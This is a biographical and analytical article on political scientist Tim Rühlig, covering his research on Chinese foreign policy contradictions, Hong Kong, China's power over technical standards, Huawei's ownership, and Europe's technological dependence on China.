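# Tim Rühlig: his career and his research on China's technology and technical standards

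## Career in outline and the doctoral research on Chinese state control

Tim Rühlig is a German political scientist who studies China's foreign policy, its technology and its relations with Europe. Since 2019 much of his research has dealt with technical standards, the voluntary specifications that let products and technologies from different makers work together. His earlier doctoral research examined how much outside constraint the Chinese party-state will accept, and why. The party-state is the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs, treated as one system of rule.

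Rühlig has worked at one university and three policy institutes. The institutes are the Swedish Institute of International Affairs (UI, after its Swedish name), a research institute in Stockholm; the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), a think tank in Berlin; and the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), the EU agency that analyses foreign and security policy. The dates up to 2024 come from his *Curriculum Vitae*, current to March 2019, and from DGAP's profile *Tim Rühlig*, last updated in September 2024.

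| Period | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2018 | University of Frankfurt, research cluster "The Formation of Normative Orders" | Associate research fellow |
| 2018–2021 | UI, Stockholm | Research analyst, then research fellow from 2019 |
| September 2021 – August 2024 | DGAP, Berlin | Research fellow, later senior research fellow |
| November 2023 – July 2024 | European Commission, on secondment from DGAP | "China fellow" at I.D.E.A., the president's advisory hub |
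| Since September 2024 | EUISS | Senior Analyst for Global China |

The title in the last row comes from Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024), which announced his arrival on 17 September 2024. The EUISS's *Analyst Team* page still listed him in 2026, under "Asia – Global China". The institute's analysts all hold the rank of Senior Analyst and stay for three to five years, so an ordinary term would keep him there until at least September 2027. His posts overlap a little more than the table suggests, because in 2023, when he was already at DGAP, a biographical note for the USCC, the commission that advises the US Congress on China, still described him as an associate researcher at UI.

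Rühlig studied political science and cultural anthropology at Tübingen (BA 2009), then international studies and peace and conflict research at Frankfurt and the Technical University of Darmstadt (MA 2012). For his master's thesis, he compared what users of popular Chinese forums and blogs wrote about Confucianism, socialism and Maoism with the official line. He did his doctorate at Frankfurt from 2013 to 2019 and received it *summa cum laude*. According to a later CV, *Dr. Tim Rühlig*, his post in the research cluster belonged to Christopher Daase's chair for international organisations, and the two wrote a book chapter together on security culture after 11 September 2001. He held visiting fellowships at UI and Stockholm University in 2015, the China Foreign Affairs University in Beijing in 2016, and the European Institute for Asian Studies in Brussels in 2018. The Beijing stay mattered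 most for the doctorate because he did most of his interviews there.

### The thesis: when China accepts limits

Chinese leaders have presented state sovereignty as the basis of international order since the 1950s, yet China has also signed treaties that restrict what it may do at home. It has kept some of them and broken others. Rühlig's thesis, "State control in times of China's rise", starts from that mismatch. It asks whether, when, how far and why China agrees to international limits on state control, by which he means the Chinese state's sovereign authority over its own affairs.

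The question rests on a distinction he draws in a 2022 policy brief for the DGAP between "rule monopolists" and "rule managers". A rule monopolist is a state that takes the crucial decisions itself. A rule manager sets a political framework and lets other actors, some of them private, agree on the rules within it. Globalised trade, climate change and cybercrime have pushed states towards managing. Western countries led this change, and most developing countries never liked it. China describes its role as that of a rule monopolist, though in some fields it acts as a rule manager.

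Two explanations of China's talk of sovereignty already existed when Rühlig wrote. According to the first, China tells weaker states what they want to hear to cover its preparations to dominate them. According to the second, China is a rational economic actor that accepts integration into a US-led economy and uses the language of sovereignty to make this easier to accept. Rühlig thinks both are misdirected because they treat China as a single actor with a plan. He wanted to know how officials and their advisers argued before a decision came out.

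Rühlig's CV lists the evidence for his thesis as official documents, speeches, the existing literature and 150 in-depth interviews, which he held in China between 2015 and 2017 with advisers, think-tank staff, regulators, politicians, experts and activists. The book that grew out of the thesis, *China's Foreign Policy Contradictions*, draws on a slightly larger set. Nele Noesselt (2023), reviewing it for *The China Quarterly*, dates the interviews from 2015 to 2020, and Omar Ramon Serrano Oswald (2023), reviewing it for *Pacific Affairs*, counts more than 160. In the DGAP brief, Rühlig calls his interviewees party-state officials, which is narrower than both the list in his CV and Noesselt's, which includes scholars, activists, diplomats and businesspeople. The difference matters because a professor in Beijing who disagrees with a ministry is weak evidence that the ministry itself is divided.

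Noesselt criticises how little the book says about its interviews. It lists only a role or affiliation, a city and a month for each. She concedes that Rühlig could hardly disclose more, given how unpredictable Chinese politics is, but she misses even a general account of his interviewees' camps and generations. He also does not say which language he used for the Beijing interviews. People tend to answer using the concepts of the scholarly community that writes in the language they are speaking, so a Chinese academic might describe the same policy rather differently in English and in Mandarin. Noesselt nonetheless accepts that the interview excerpts show real division among academics, think tanks and party factions.

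Rühlig's answer, drawn from this material, begins with the party's hold on power. For decades the party earned its domestic legitimacy through growth, which came from exports and from cheap labour that moved to the cities. Demographic change has used up the advantage of cheap labour. The planned economy left a habit of misallocating money, and local governments short of revenue have fed a property bubble. China therefore has to move into more innovative industries and get its households to spend more, but this transition itself threatens social stability. Officials agree that growth must continue but disagree on how much of it should come from openness to world markets and how much from self-reliance.

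National pride is the party's other source of legitimacy, and on Rühlig's account the leadership has relied on it more as growth has become less certain. In the official story, Mao unified a humiliated country, Deng Xiaoping made it prosperous and Xi Jinping is returning it to its rightful place. Some officials want the world to respect China as a responsible and peaceful great power, while others favour a more chauvinistic nationalism and see concessions to foreigners as weakness.

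These disagreements matter more because, in Rühlig's account, no single office decides foreign policy. Ministries, the army, party agencies, provinces, state-owned firms and well-connected private entrepreneurs all compete for influence over it. Their positions depend partly on their mandates. Local authorities defend a financial system that feeds local industry, while the central bank and the financial regulators want deeper integration with global institutions. Careers matter too, as diplomats who have served abroad care more about China's reputation than cadres who have stayed at home. Some have money at stake, which is how corruption enters foreign policy. All of them defend their positions in the party's own vocabulary, so the apparatus looks united from outside. What China does about a given treaty then depends on which source of legitimacy is at stake and who handles the matter.

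This may not show that vulnerability explains more than confidence. In *Unlocking anti-fragile China*, a 2021 essay for the Berlin research institute MERICS, Nis Grünberg describes leaders who are convinced that their system is proving superior but also aware of the fault lines that weaken it. If that is right, evidence of worry is not evidence against confidence. Rühlig's position can accommodate this only in part. He does not deny that confidence and pride in China's rise influence policy, but he considers them small elements beside fear for the regime's security, and interviews are a poor way to measure the relative weight of two motives. He has nevertheless kept to the idea. An EUISS notice of his later work there mentions a paper called "China – A fragile power?".

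*A Revanchist Chinese Foreign Policy, with Xi Jinping's Politics in Command* (Friso Stevens, 2025) challenges the fragmentation argument more directly. It builds on Steve Tsang's theory of "Party-state Realism", in which the party, meaning Xi, "leads everything". Rühlig had anticipated a similar objection. He grants that Xi has recentralised power but holds that competition among institutions has survived, and he treats the recentralisation as itself partly a response to domestic weakness. However, the interviews from 2015 to 2017 fall almost entirely within Xi's first term as party leader, and even the book's longer series stops in 2020, so they can show that the apparatus was divided then but not how divided it has remained.

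### Three cases in the 2022 book

Oxford University Press published the revised work as *China's Foreign Policy Contradictions* on 29 April 2022. Rühlig uses the political scientist Ernst-Otto Czempiel's division of international politics into security, political rule and economic welfare, and takes one case from each: the responsibility to protect, Hong Kong and the World Trade Organization. In each case he compares two decisions or policies in which China treated its sovereignty differently. This design is sensible because a general theory of Chinese assertiveness, or of Chinese pragmatism, would probably explain only one of the two.

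The responsibility to protect, or R2P, is the norm that every state must protect its population from mass atrocities, that other states should help it do so, and that they may act through the United Nations when it plainly fails. China accepted the first two parts but was wary of intervention, and it successfully pushed for a version in which the Security Council, where China has a veto, must authorise any action. In 2011 China voted to refer Libya to the International Criminal Court and abstained on the resolution that led to NATO's bombing, but it then vetoed one draft resolution after another on Syria. By Rühlig's count, China had cast 16 vetoes by 2022, of which 12 fell in the decade after 2012 and concerned texts with R2P language. He explains the change by the two versions of national pride, the wish to appear responsible and the memory of humiliation by the West. He gives economic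 interest less weight here, although China had many workers to evacuate from Libya and few in Syria.

Reviewers like this chapter least. Vincent Chang's 2022 review in *International Affairs* questions whether there is a contradiction to explain. India and other large developing states also contest R2P, the legal basis for intervention without the host state's consent is thin, and the 2005 UN resolution provides for a case-by-case approach, so what Rühlig calls unprincipled may be what the text permits. Serrano Oswald objects that the two decisions were not independent, since NATO's conduct in Libya shaped how people in China saw Syria, and wanted more on that link. Caroline Seil, then a master's student at Leiden University, attacks the comparison itself in *Behind China's contradictory foreign policies*, a review for the university. Rühlig says conditions in the two countries were fairly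 similar, but the Arab League had asked for a no-fly zone over Libya, whereas there was no regional consensus on Syria, and China had always said it gave weight to regional organisations. Her objection is the most damaging of the three because it offers a consistent rule that would explain both decisions without quarrels inside the party-state.

Hong Kong is a different kind of case because Beijing regards the city as a domestic matter but made treaty commitments about it. In the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984, China promised Hong Kong a high degree of autonomy for fifty years from 1997. Article 23 of the city's Basic Law required it to pass national security legislation, and Article 45 set the election of its chief executive by universal suffrage as the eventual aim. For more than twenty years, Beijing put little pressure on Hong Kong to pass the security legislation, but it refused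 every compromise on elections despite the promise of universal suffrage. In 2020 Beijing imposed its own national security law on the city, which Rühlig considers a breach of the treaty.

Rühlig again bases his explanation on legitimacy. Beijing had reasons for restraint, since Hong Kong brought in foreign investment and technology, served as a laboratory for liberal economic policies, and had a business elite with influence in Beijing. But reunification is central to the nationalist story, and there Beijing put control first. Chang finds the chapter instructive but notes that the dilemmas seem to be those of the top leadership, with little sign of factions fighting over them. This supports the part of Rühlig's argument about legitimacy but gives little support to the part about fragmentation. Chang adds that the book does not consider whether growing geopolitical isolation, and the accompanying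 sense of emergency, pushed Beijing towards the 2020 law. Noesselt makes the same criticism of the whole study, arguing that a more hostile international environment might explain changes that Rühlig attributes to domestic politics.

The full argument works best in the trade chapter, where one can name the institutions on either side and say what each stood to lose. Since joining the World Trade Organization in 2001, China has complied with the rulings of its dispute settlement body more reliably than most other large economies, but it has continued to violate its accession commitments in banking. Rühlig attributes the good record to officials who wanted liberal reform and used WTO membership to get it, to concern for China's reputation, and at first to inexperience with how disputes worked. Banking matters more directly to the party's survival, because the state holds down the return on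 savings and directs credit according to political priorities, and local governments, whose cadres tend to be more protectionist, rely on that credit. Chang calls this the most compelling of the three cases, although he remarks that specialists in China's political economy will not find the conclusion new.

Concern for legitimacy helps to explain decisions in all the cases, but the evidence for fragmentation is uneven. It is well documented for trade and doubtful for Hong Kong, while for R2P simpler explanations are also plausible. Chang and Noesselt both still value the book for its detailed interviews and for correcting the picture of China as a single actor. Chang also objects that it offers little theoretical appraisal of the contradictions it finds, though this is more an omission than an error.

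Rühlig also concludes that if Chinese policy comes out of unsettled domestic arguments, no coherent "China Model" exists for other countries to adopt. He does not find this reassuring, because China covers its inconsistencies by insisting that terms such as free trade, human rights and the rule of law have no universal meaning and depend on context. It also prefers loose frameworks to precise rules. This makes international law less predictable, which favours the strong. In Noesselt's summary, he advises Western governments not to try to contain China, to take account of both its wish for status and its leaders' domestic worries, and to keep the supporters of a rules-based order united.

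### Hong Kong's protesters and Europe's political values

Alongside the thesis, Rühlig wrote a series of pieces on Hong Kong that look at the conflict from the protesters' perspective. The series began with the Umbrella Movement, the 2014 protests for a free choice of the city's chief executive. In a UI paper of November 2015, he treated the movement as a search for self-determination. In *China Perspectives* in 2016, he studied it through the protest songs that supporters put on YouTube, and in the same year he and Johan Lagerkvist compared its use of memory and tradition with that of the 1989 Tiananmen movement. A 72-page article of 2017 focused on the protesters' own voices. He returned to the subject in 2019 with a piece on judicial independence and in 2020, the year of the security law, with a short book in Swedish whose title translates as "Hong Kong – city of protests". A longer book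 in German, "the forgotten city of hope", was under review in March 2019 but is missing from his publication list of November 2020.

His first large collaborative project in Stockholm examined Europe's conduct rather than China's. In 2018 he held the rotating post of coordinator of the European Think-tank Network on China, and Revista IDEES's note on Rühlig names him as lead editor of that year's report, which assessed the role of political values in Europe's relations with China. His co-editors were Björn Jerdén, Frans-Paul van der Putten, John Seaman, Miguel Otero and Alice Ekman, who is now research director at the EUISS. Rühlig co-wrote the introduction and wrote a chapter on whether Europe should take a "principled" or a "pragmatic" approach. The editors presented the report at the European Parliament and the Commission, among other places, and according to his CV the US State Department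 put it on a recommended reading list for its diplomatic missions. Rühlig himself had reservations about European policy at the time. In September 2018 the title of his article for *The Diplomat* described the EU's new resolution on China as "principled but not strategic".

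## Technical standards as a source of power: the work begun in Stockholm

Rühlig was still working on political values in Europe's China policy when he began to advise European organisations on China's approach to technical standards. His CV of November 2020, hosted by the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, lists commissioned studies and advice on the subject since 2018. His clients included the European Commission's department for the internal market and industry, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, the Swedish Standards Institute, two Swedish industry associations and the Brussels office of the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Greens.

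On 18 February 2019 he and Björn Fägersten, a head of programme at UI, presented the topic to a Swedish roundtable at the institute. In March Fägersten and Rühlig published *China's standard power and its geopolitical implications for Europe* (2019). Later that year he spoke about standards at Ericsson, at a meeting of the Romanian EU presidency in Bucharest and at a workshop in Shanghai. In March 2020 he presented a report for the Böll Foundation, *Technical Standardisation, China, and the Future International Order*. The record does not include his reasons for choosing the subject. Some of the bodies whose way of working he wants to preserve had commissioned his advice.

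### Who writes the standards

A standard can be as simple as the A4 format, which lets paper from any mill work in printers from any maker. Most standards are far more complicated, and engineers negotiate them in organisations that divide the work by field.

| Field | International | European | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | European Committee for Standardization (CEN) | Standardization Administration of China |
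| Electrical | International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) | European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC) | Standardization Administration of China |
| Telecommunications | International Telecommunication Union (ITU); Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) | European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) | Several bodies, including the China Communications Standards Association |

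The ITU sets the basic framework for telecommunications, while 3GPP and other groups work out the details, including those of 5G mobile networks. In ISO and the IEC, technical committees draft the standards, so Fägersten and Rühlig treat the secretariats of these committees as the most important measure of influence. By that measure, the EU's members together were far ahead of the United States and China in 2019.

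In the West, companies do most of this work. European authorities license a small number of standards bodies, and a European standard automatically overrides any conflicting national one. In the United States, the market is supposed to choose between rival standards. In China, the party-state ran the whole system for many years.

### Three sources of Chinese influence

Fägersten and Rühlig trace China's growing influence over technical standards to a reform of its domestic system, its posts in the international bodies, and the standards it takes abroad with its infrastructure projects.

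China had long used its own standards mainly to protect young industries from foreign competitors. A law in force since January 2018 added a market tier, in which associations of companies may write their own standards. Ministries, provinces and local authorities still issue theirs, and China has set no order of precedence among the voluntary ones. Much as in Rühlig's thesis, the explanation is that slower growth forces the party to encourage private innovation, but the party will not give up control. A side effect of the reform is that some associations make money by issuing standards, so they have an interest in issuing as many as possible.

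The evidence on China's influence in the international standards bodies is mixed. ISO had just had a Chinese president, and the IEC had chosen one. According to figures from DIN, the German standards institute, China's share of both committee and working group secretariats in ISO rose between 2011 and 2018 but stayed below about a tenth. China had roughly drawn level with France, Britain and Japan in ISO but remained behind Germany and the United States. It was weaker in the IEC, where those five countries and Italy all held more committee secretariats, although it took part in about as many committees as the most active of them.

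Posts do not guarantee results, however. According to Fägersten and Rühlig, most Chinese proposals for new standards fail at a very early stage, and some do not make clear what problem the standard should solve. They blame the quotas in Chinese standardisation plans, which set how many proposals each administration should submit. Officials who miss the number may damage their careers. This explanation is plausible, but the two give no rejection rate for China or any other country, so it is hard to tell how unusual the failures are.

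They identify careers as one of four motives, along with influence over institutions that China did not found, income for Chinese companies, and the prestige of being a great power with advanced technology. A large number of weak proposals would fit the divided party-state described in Rühlig's thesis. Yet the two also write that party-state control helps China present a united position abroad. Rühlig addressed this tension two years later by distinguishing between fields. He thinks observers often overestimate China's unity, but finds fairly close coordination in priorities such as 5G, where a promotion group brings together public agencies, research institutes and companies.

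China can also bypass the international bodies. Its Belt and Road Initiative finances and builds infrastructure across Asia, Africa and Europe, often to Chinese specifications. A specification that spreads this way becomes a de facto standard, which prevails through use without adoption by a formal standards body. By 2019 China had translated more than 500 of its standards into English and written general clauses on standards into memorandums with partner countries. If a tender requires the Chinese standard, a European company that follows ISO's may not qualify. Fägersten and Rühlig consider the policy short-sighted even for China, because it relieves Chinese companies of the pressure to make products that meet global standards.

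They advised Europe to welcome China in ISO and the IEC, to insist that it follow the rules there, and above all to prevent it from founding a rival organisation. Europe also had to offer an alternative to Chinese infrastructure. The EU's 2018 strategy for connecting Europe and Asia had no budget.

### Technical standardisation power

In a second UI brief, *China, Europe and the New Power Competition over Technical Standards* (2021), Rühlig turned these observations into the concept of "technical standardization power". He set out four dimensions in which standards give states power: economic, legal, political and discursive. Although he did not define the term in one sentence, it amounts to a state's capacity to shape standards and gain from them in these four ways.

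Power over technical standards is different from market share. A company can sell many phones and still owe royalties to rivals whose patents the phones use. A large home market helps a country set standards because early sales there give others an example to follow, but Rühlig treats it as one of several sources of influence.

Standards also differ from regulation, which a government can enforce, but they can have indirect legal force. A regulation may refer to a standard as the easiest way to comply, and the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade obliges a country to justify domestic standards that depart from international ones, for example on grounds of health or safety. Rühlig counts this force as part of standardisation power.

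The economic dimension works mainly through patents. Suppose a company has patented a way of transmitting data and 3GPP writes it into the 5G standard. Every maker of 5G phones must then use the invention, because a phone without it would not work with the network. The patent is now "standard-essential", and its owner must license it to everyone on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The owner therefore cannot shut competitors out, but can charge each of them a fee. A competitor that had backed a different method must also pay to redesign its products. Rühlig cites an estimate that a third of 5G consists of such patented technology.

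The duty to license limits the dependence that an international standard can create. The danger is greater where standards are still national, as railway standards largely are. If country A builds a line to country B's specifications for track gauge, traction and voltage, only suppliers from B can maintain or extend it. B could demand political concessions in return. Even if B demands nothing, A will hesitate to oppose it on a matter B cares about. Rühlig sees this risk in Chinese-financed lines in Indonesia, Nigeria and Laos and between Ethiopia and Djibouti. He also describes "package deals" that tie Chinese loans to the adoption of Chinese standards. But he gives no case in which China has used a railway to extract a concession.

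The discursive dimension concerns what people come to regard as normal technology. Rühlig's example is WAPI, a Chinese alternative to Wi-Fi that promised better performance but had weaker privacy. International bodies rejected it, largely for procedural reasons by Rühlig's account, and the world kept the more private technology. The choice of a standard can therefore affect privacy even when nobody makes it for that purpose.

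Rühlig uses figures to show that China's power had grown by 2021. Chinese companies held around a quarter of the votes in 3GPP's general assembly, while companies from all European countries together held about a third. China also held around one-third of the patents declared essential to 5G, compared with 7 per cent for 4G, although companies declare their own patents essential, so this share reflects their ambition as well as their success.

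Rühlig draws the bolder conclusion that China takes part in international standards bodies out of a "craving for power" and not because it accepts them. His evidence is China's record at home, where the share of new standards that came from international bodies fell from up to 70 per cent in the late 1990s to no more than 21 per cent by 2017. These figures are not enough to support this, because a country that protects its own industries, as he and Fägersten had said China did, would also adopt fewer foreign standards, whatever it wanted from ISO.

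### Huawei as the hard case

Companies hold many of the votes and patents in these figures. Those votes and patents add to China's power only if the party-state can direct the companies or at least benefits from what they do. Huawei, the leading supplier of 5G equipment, is the hardest case to judge because it is a private firm that says its employees own it. Rühlig had examined Huawei in three papers before he published his concept.

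The earliest of these papers, *5G and the US–China Tech Rivalry*, came out in June 2019, a month after the US government cut Huawei off from American technology. Rühlig wrote it with John Seaman of the French institute Ifri and Daniel Voelsen of the German institute SWP. They argued that governments that see a geopolitical conflict judge a supplier by its home country, while those that see a network security problem look for technical precautions. The three favoured a mixture of these approaches, which they called "geopolitics light". They reported more than 300 Communist Party cells inside Huawei but found the party's actual influence "hard to gauge from the outside".

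Rühlig and Maja Björk, an analyst at UI, then argued in *What to Make of the Huawei Debate?* (2020) that banning Huawei would do little for security. Engineers and hackers had told them that China could shut down European networks with or without Huawei equipment, and Chinese spies mostly get in through deceptive messages and applications. They argued that better encryption, back-up capacity and a mix of suppliers would protect Europe better. A ban made more sense to them as a way to reduce dependence on China, but even then they preferred a wider choice of suppliers and patents. They noted that the Chinese operations of Ericsson and Nokia also have Communist Party cells, so the cells at Huawei are weak evidence of special party control.

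For his third paper, *Who Controls Huawei?* (2020), Rühlig put his questions to the company. Huawei Technologies, which makes most of the equipment, belongs to a holding company owned by its founder, Ren Zhengfei, and its trade union, through which about 97,000 employees hold shares. Some analysts had reasoned that because the Communist Party controls every trade union in China, it also controls Huawei. Huawei replied that the union's committee has no say over the share scheme and that separate laws govern the two. Rühlig could not settle the question from outside the company, so he looked at how the shareholders choose their representatives.

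Before the vote, a nomination team in each of nine sectors of Huawei, usually made up of seven to nine people, helps to draw up a list of candidates. Together the teams select about 500 people and then reduce the list to 109. Employees with shares elect 83 of these candidates to a 115-member commission, which elects the board. The other 32 members of the commission hold their seats by virtue of office. Huawei told Rühlig that it has no specific rules on who may help to form the teams. The criteria for candidates are also vague and include a "spirit of dedication". None of the Huawei employees he spoke to knew about the process. He concludes that the employees own the company but do not control it, and that anyone who wants to control Huawei must control the nomination teams.

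Huawei insisted that the party plays no part in the nominations or elections. Rühlig answers that nothing in Huawei's rules would prevent the party from doing so. He adds that Chinese law requires every organisation to support intelligence work, that no independent court could protect a company that refused, and that Huawei has very probably received massive state support. *The Wall Street Journal* had estimated this support at up to $75 billion over 25 years, which Huawei denied. Rühlig considers it likely that the party-state has enough control over Huawei to use Europe's dependence on the company to extract political concessions.

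The nomination rules are good evidence that ordinary shareholders do not run Huawei, but poor evidence that the party does. Huawei says that long-serving experts and managers form the teams, and a company run by its own senior managers would probably have similar rules. Rühlig is more convincing when he argues that Huawei could hardly refuse an order, a narrower claim that rests more on China's laws and courts than on anything peculiar to the company. He did not think this justified a complete ban. Only Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia supplied the radio equipment for 5G, and excluding one of them would leave Europe with less variety, so he recommended a large cut in Huawei's market share. The argument over the company was still going on five years later, when Rühlig (2025) returned to it in a paper for Ifri with Germany as the critical case.

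An order in a crisis also differs from the daily work of standard-setting, where engineers argue over details in many meetings. For that work, the 2021 brief mostly describes incentives rather than commands: subsidies, cheap loans, favourable procurement, and numerical targets for state-owned firms that private firms are encouraged to copy. There is therefore better evidence that the party-state helps Chinese companies influence standards than that it tells them which standards to support.

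### How far China's influence reaches

Rühlig published his largest set of evidence from companies, *The Shape of Things to Come* (Rühlig, 2021), in December 2021, after moving to DGAP. The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China surveyed its members for the paper, and Rühlig followed up with in-depth interviews. He describes a Chinese standards system that has moved from "state-controlled" to "state-centric". Foreign companies can now help to write Chinese standards, and many do, notably in construction, petrochemicals and information technology. But they face obstacles including high fees, limits on their votes and restricted access to technical leadership posts.

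Rühlig is more cautious about China's influence abroad than the report's title, which refers to a race for control. He writes that China is "not yet dominating" international standardisation. He measures its progress by six indicators: leadership posts, participation, contributions to standards, essential patents, the judgement of experts, and the use of Chinese standards in Belt and Road projects. Patents and expert judgement are better evidence of whether China has changed the content of a standard than posts and participation, which mostly measure effort.

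Rühlig acknowledges that rich countries still hold most of the leading positions, which is an obvious objection to any talk of a Chinese takeover. His 2021 brief placed China considerably behind Germany, the United States, France, Britain and Japan in secretariats held across ISO and the IEC. But he argues that the trend matters, and that the way China advances matters more. He regards some growth as natural for a country with China's economy and finds its strategies not radically different from those of Western states. In his view, China stands out because its authorities systematically support its companies.

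*The tech standards that shape the future*, a think-tank analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations, puts more weight on merit. It attributes China's position to the technical quality and economic power of its companies, and treats coordinated voting for Chinese standards as an exception to a record of largely following the rules. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because state money pays for research, research produces better proposals, and a committee that accepts the better proposal has followed its rules. Whether this counts as merit or as an unfair advantage depends on one's view of the subsidy, and the number of secretariats held cannot settle it.

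Rühlig's main fear, a split into rival systems, had not come true by the end of 2021. In 2019 he and Fägersten had reported rumours of an "Asian Standardization Organization". By early 2021 he could cite a proposal from China Standards 2035, a state-sponsored research project, for a forum that would write regional standards for Belt and Road countries. China had also signed 90 agreements on standards with 52 countries and regions, though Chinese experts admitted that most were vague and had little effect. China's official strategy, published in October 2021, did not include the forum. Rühlig warned that the idea might return, but its absence fits the outcome he had recommended, in which the existing bodies adapt to a stronger China and continue to cooperate. He told Europe to prepare for the alternative, competition between rival institutions. He thought two other possible outcomes, competition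 inside the existing bodies and friendly coexistence between separate ones, would not last.

Rühlig later took the argument to new audiences. In a German-language study for the Friedrich Naumann Foundation (2023), which is close to Germany's liberal party, he stressed that standards affect national security and human rights although the public hardly notices them. In Washington, he discussed his research on a CSIS podcast, *Chinese Influence through Technical Standardization Power*, and used standards as the test case in his testimony to the USCC, *Transatlantic tech de-risking from China* (2023). European policy had meanwhile moved closer to his view. In *Technical Standardization and Innovation in a Changing Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), he recalls that most Europeans had considered standards largely non-political only a few years before the Commission, with great urgency, presented its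 own strategy in early 2022. He also took part in carrying out that strategy; his 2025 biography lists the Commission's High-Level Forum on Standardisation and a China task force of the European standards bodies.

A 2025 report by Clingendael, a Dutch institute of international relations, describes Europe's position more harshly. According to a summary published by PubAffairs Bruxelles, China has used China Standards 2035 and the Belt and Road to align its companies, state institutions and diplomacy behind one objective. That is more unity than Rühlig found in 2021, when the boldest idea from China Standards 2035 had failed to reach official policy. The report's criticism of Europe is closer to his own: the EU's 2022 strategy still lacks key steps for implementation, and its approach remains fragmented and short of resources, so it risks losing control over future rules for products as different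 as digital communications and car chips.

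## Dependence on Chinese technology: DGAP and the European Commission

After Rühlig moved to Berlin, he continued to work on standards and mobile networks, but increasingly as parts of the larger problem of dependence on Chinese technology. Standards are only one source of this dependence. Regardless of who wrote the standards, a European carmaker may need Chinese factories to package its chips, and a city may rely on Chinese surveillance cameras.

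### Digital Power China

Much of the new work came out of Digital Power China, a research consortium that Rühlig convened and at first co-chaired with Carlo Fischione, a professor at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. It pairs technology experts with China experts. Rühlig, for example, wrote about mobile networks with Liesbet van der Perre, an engineer at KU Leuven in Belgium. Fischione wrote about AI and connected devices with Sanne van der Lugt and Frans-Paul van der Putten, one of Rühlig's co-editors on the 2018 report about political values. By 2024 the consortium had 21 members from 12 institutions in ten countries.

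It published reports in January 2022, January 2023 and May 2024, as well as a podcast that Rühlig hosted. The German Foreign Office funded the second report, and the British science ministry and the Dutch government's China Knowledge Network funded the third. Rühlig edited all three, but each chapter's authors are responsible for its content, so not every finding is his.

In the introduction to the first report, Rühlig's *China's Digital Power* (2022), Rogier Creemers and his co-authors divide the effects of China's technology on Europe into four types. The economic effect is unfair competition, because Chinese companies receive state support and face looser rules on data and the environment. The political effect is that Beijing can demand concessions from countries that rely on its technology. The security effects are espionage and sabotage through Chinese equipment. The "ideational" effect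 concerns values, because as digital technology enters more of daily life, it matters whether its design suits a liberal democracy. These types resemble Rühlig's four dimensions of standardisation power, with security in place of law.

The chapters apply it to different material. Jan-Peter Kleinhans and John Lee found that Europe increasingly depends on China for the last steps of chipmaking (assembly, testing and packaging), which European policymakers had largely ignored. Another team read the tweets of 25 Chinese government accounts based in the EU during the four weeks around the 2020 US election. They found attempts to influence what Europeans thought of the United States, but could not yet connect these to the Chinese government's accounts elsewhere.

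### Four risks that pull apart

The second report, Rühlig's *Europe's Strategic Technology Autonomy from China* (2023), starts from what Europe wants to protect, because a list of harmful effects does not tell a government what to do about them. The EU had by then adopted the goal of "Open Strategic Autonomy", roughly the ability to act without being constrained by technological dependence. Rühlig wrote the introduction with Kleinhans, who worked at the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. They complain that officials used the phrase for different aims and so recommended conflicting policies. They divide the goal into four: resilient supply chains, national security, values and sustainability, and technological competitiveness. They no longer give political pressure its own heading, but ask how likely the supplier's government is to exploit each dependence.

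Their best example is older computer chips. Chipmakers label their processes in nanometres, and a smaller number generally means a newer process. The EU was planning subsidies for the most advanced factories, which then worked at 5 nanometres and existed only in Taiwan and South Korea. But Europe's makers of industrial and medical equipment mostly use chips of 40, 90 or 180 nanometres, and China was adding capacity for older chips. Between early 2017 and early 2022, China bought more than $92 billion of chipmaking equipment, almost all of it for older processes. That was over five times as much as Europe bought.

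The Chinese factories would ease a worldwide shortage of such plants, but they would also make Europe rely on a state that it calls a systemic rival. They would hurt Europe's competitiveness too, since engineers are still improving the older processes for sensors, microcontrollers and power electronics. A government concerned only with supply would welcome the Chinese factories, while one concerned mainly with security would look for suppliers in friendly countries, and one concerned mainly with competitiveness would pay for factories at home. Kleinhans and Rühlig conclude that Europe should invest in the older processes itself. The case for doing so is perhaps stronger than they make it, because the extra Chinese factories would protect European buyers from a fire or an earthquake elsewhere, but not from an embargo by Beijing.

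Facial recognition raises a special question of values that old chips do not. European law can limit the damage to privacy but cannot fix security flaws in the cameras, and Europe has no competitive industry of its own. The market leader, Hikvision, is a Chinese state-owned company involved in human rights violations in Xinjiang. The European Parliament used its cameras until 2021.

Kleinhans and Rühlig propose that officials first map who supplies what in a given technology, assess the four risks, consider the supplier's government, and only then choose a policy. This should prevent some mistakes, such as answering a security problem with a research subsidy. The procedure does not specify how much competitiveness to give up for a given amount of security. Kleinhans and Rühlig found no fixed ranking of the four risks across technologies, and they recommend taking their own comparisons "with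 a pinch of salt".

### The testimony of June 2023

On 15 June 2023 Rühlig presented the four risks to the USCC in Washington. He argued that the United States and China compete for power largely through technology, and that states can use other countries' dependence as a weapon. He thought decoupling, or cutting ties altogether, would be enormously expensive and would hurt Europe far more than the United States. He preferred de-risking, which means reducing the dangers of dependence on China without ending economic ties. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had already committed the EU to this approach. But governments must identify risks before they can reduce them, and in Rühlig's view neither the EU nor the United States had a clear list. Since giving up Chinese technology also has costs, he argued that governments should weigh these against each risk before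 choosing a policy instrument.

He then applied this reasoning to standards. As in his earlier papers, he objected to the party-state's role in setting them, not to China's growing influence itself, and advised cooperation within the existing bodies. He now also proposed separate remedies for each risk.

| Risk | How standards contribute to it | Some of Rühlig's remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chains | A country that builds to Chinese specifications may have to keep buying from Chinese suppliers | Joint US–EU support for particular international standards; loans for infrastructure that uses them |
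| National security | The developers of a technology may know its weaknesses best | A register of security-relevant standards projects, possibly within NATO; more officials in standards bodies |
| Political values | Standards bodies consider technical and economic merit but not fundamental values | Human rights as a criterion in fields such as AI; money for civil society groups to take part |
| Competitiveness | China subsidises standards work and tries to control the pricing of essential patents | More public money for standards work and teaching; a joint case at the World Trade Organization |

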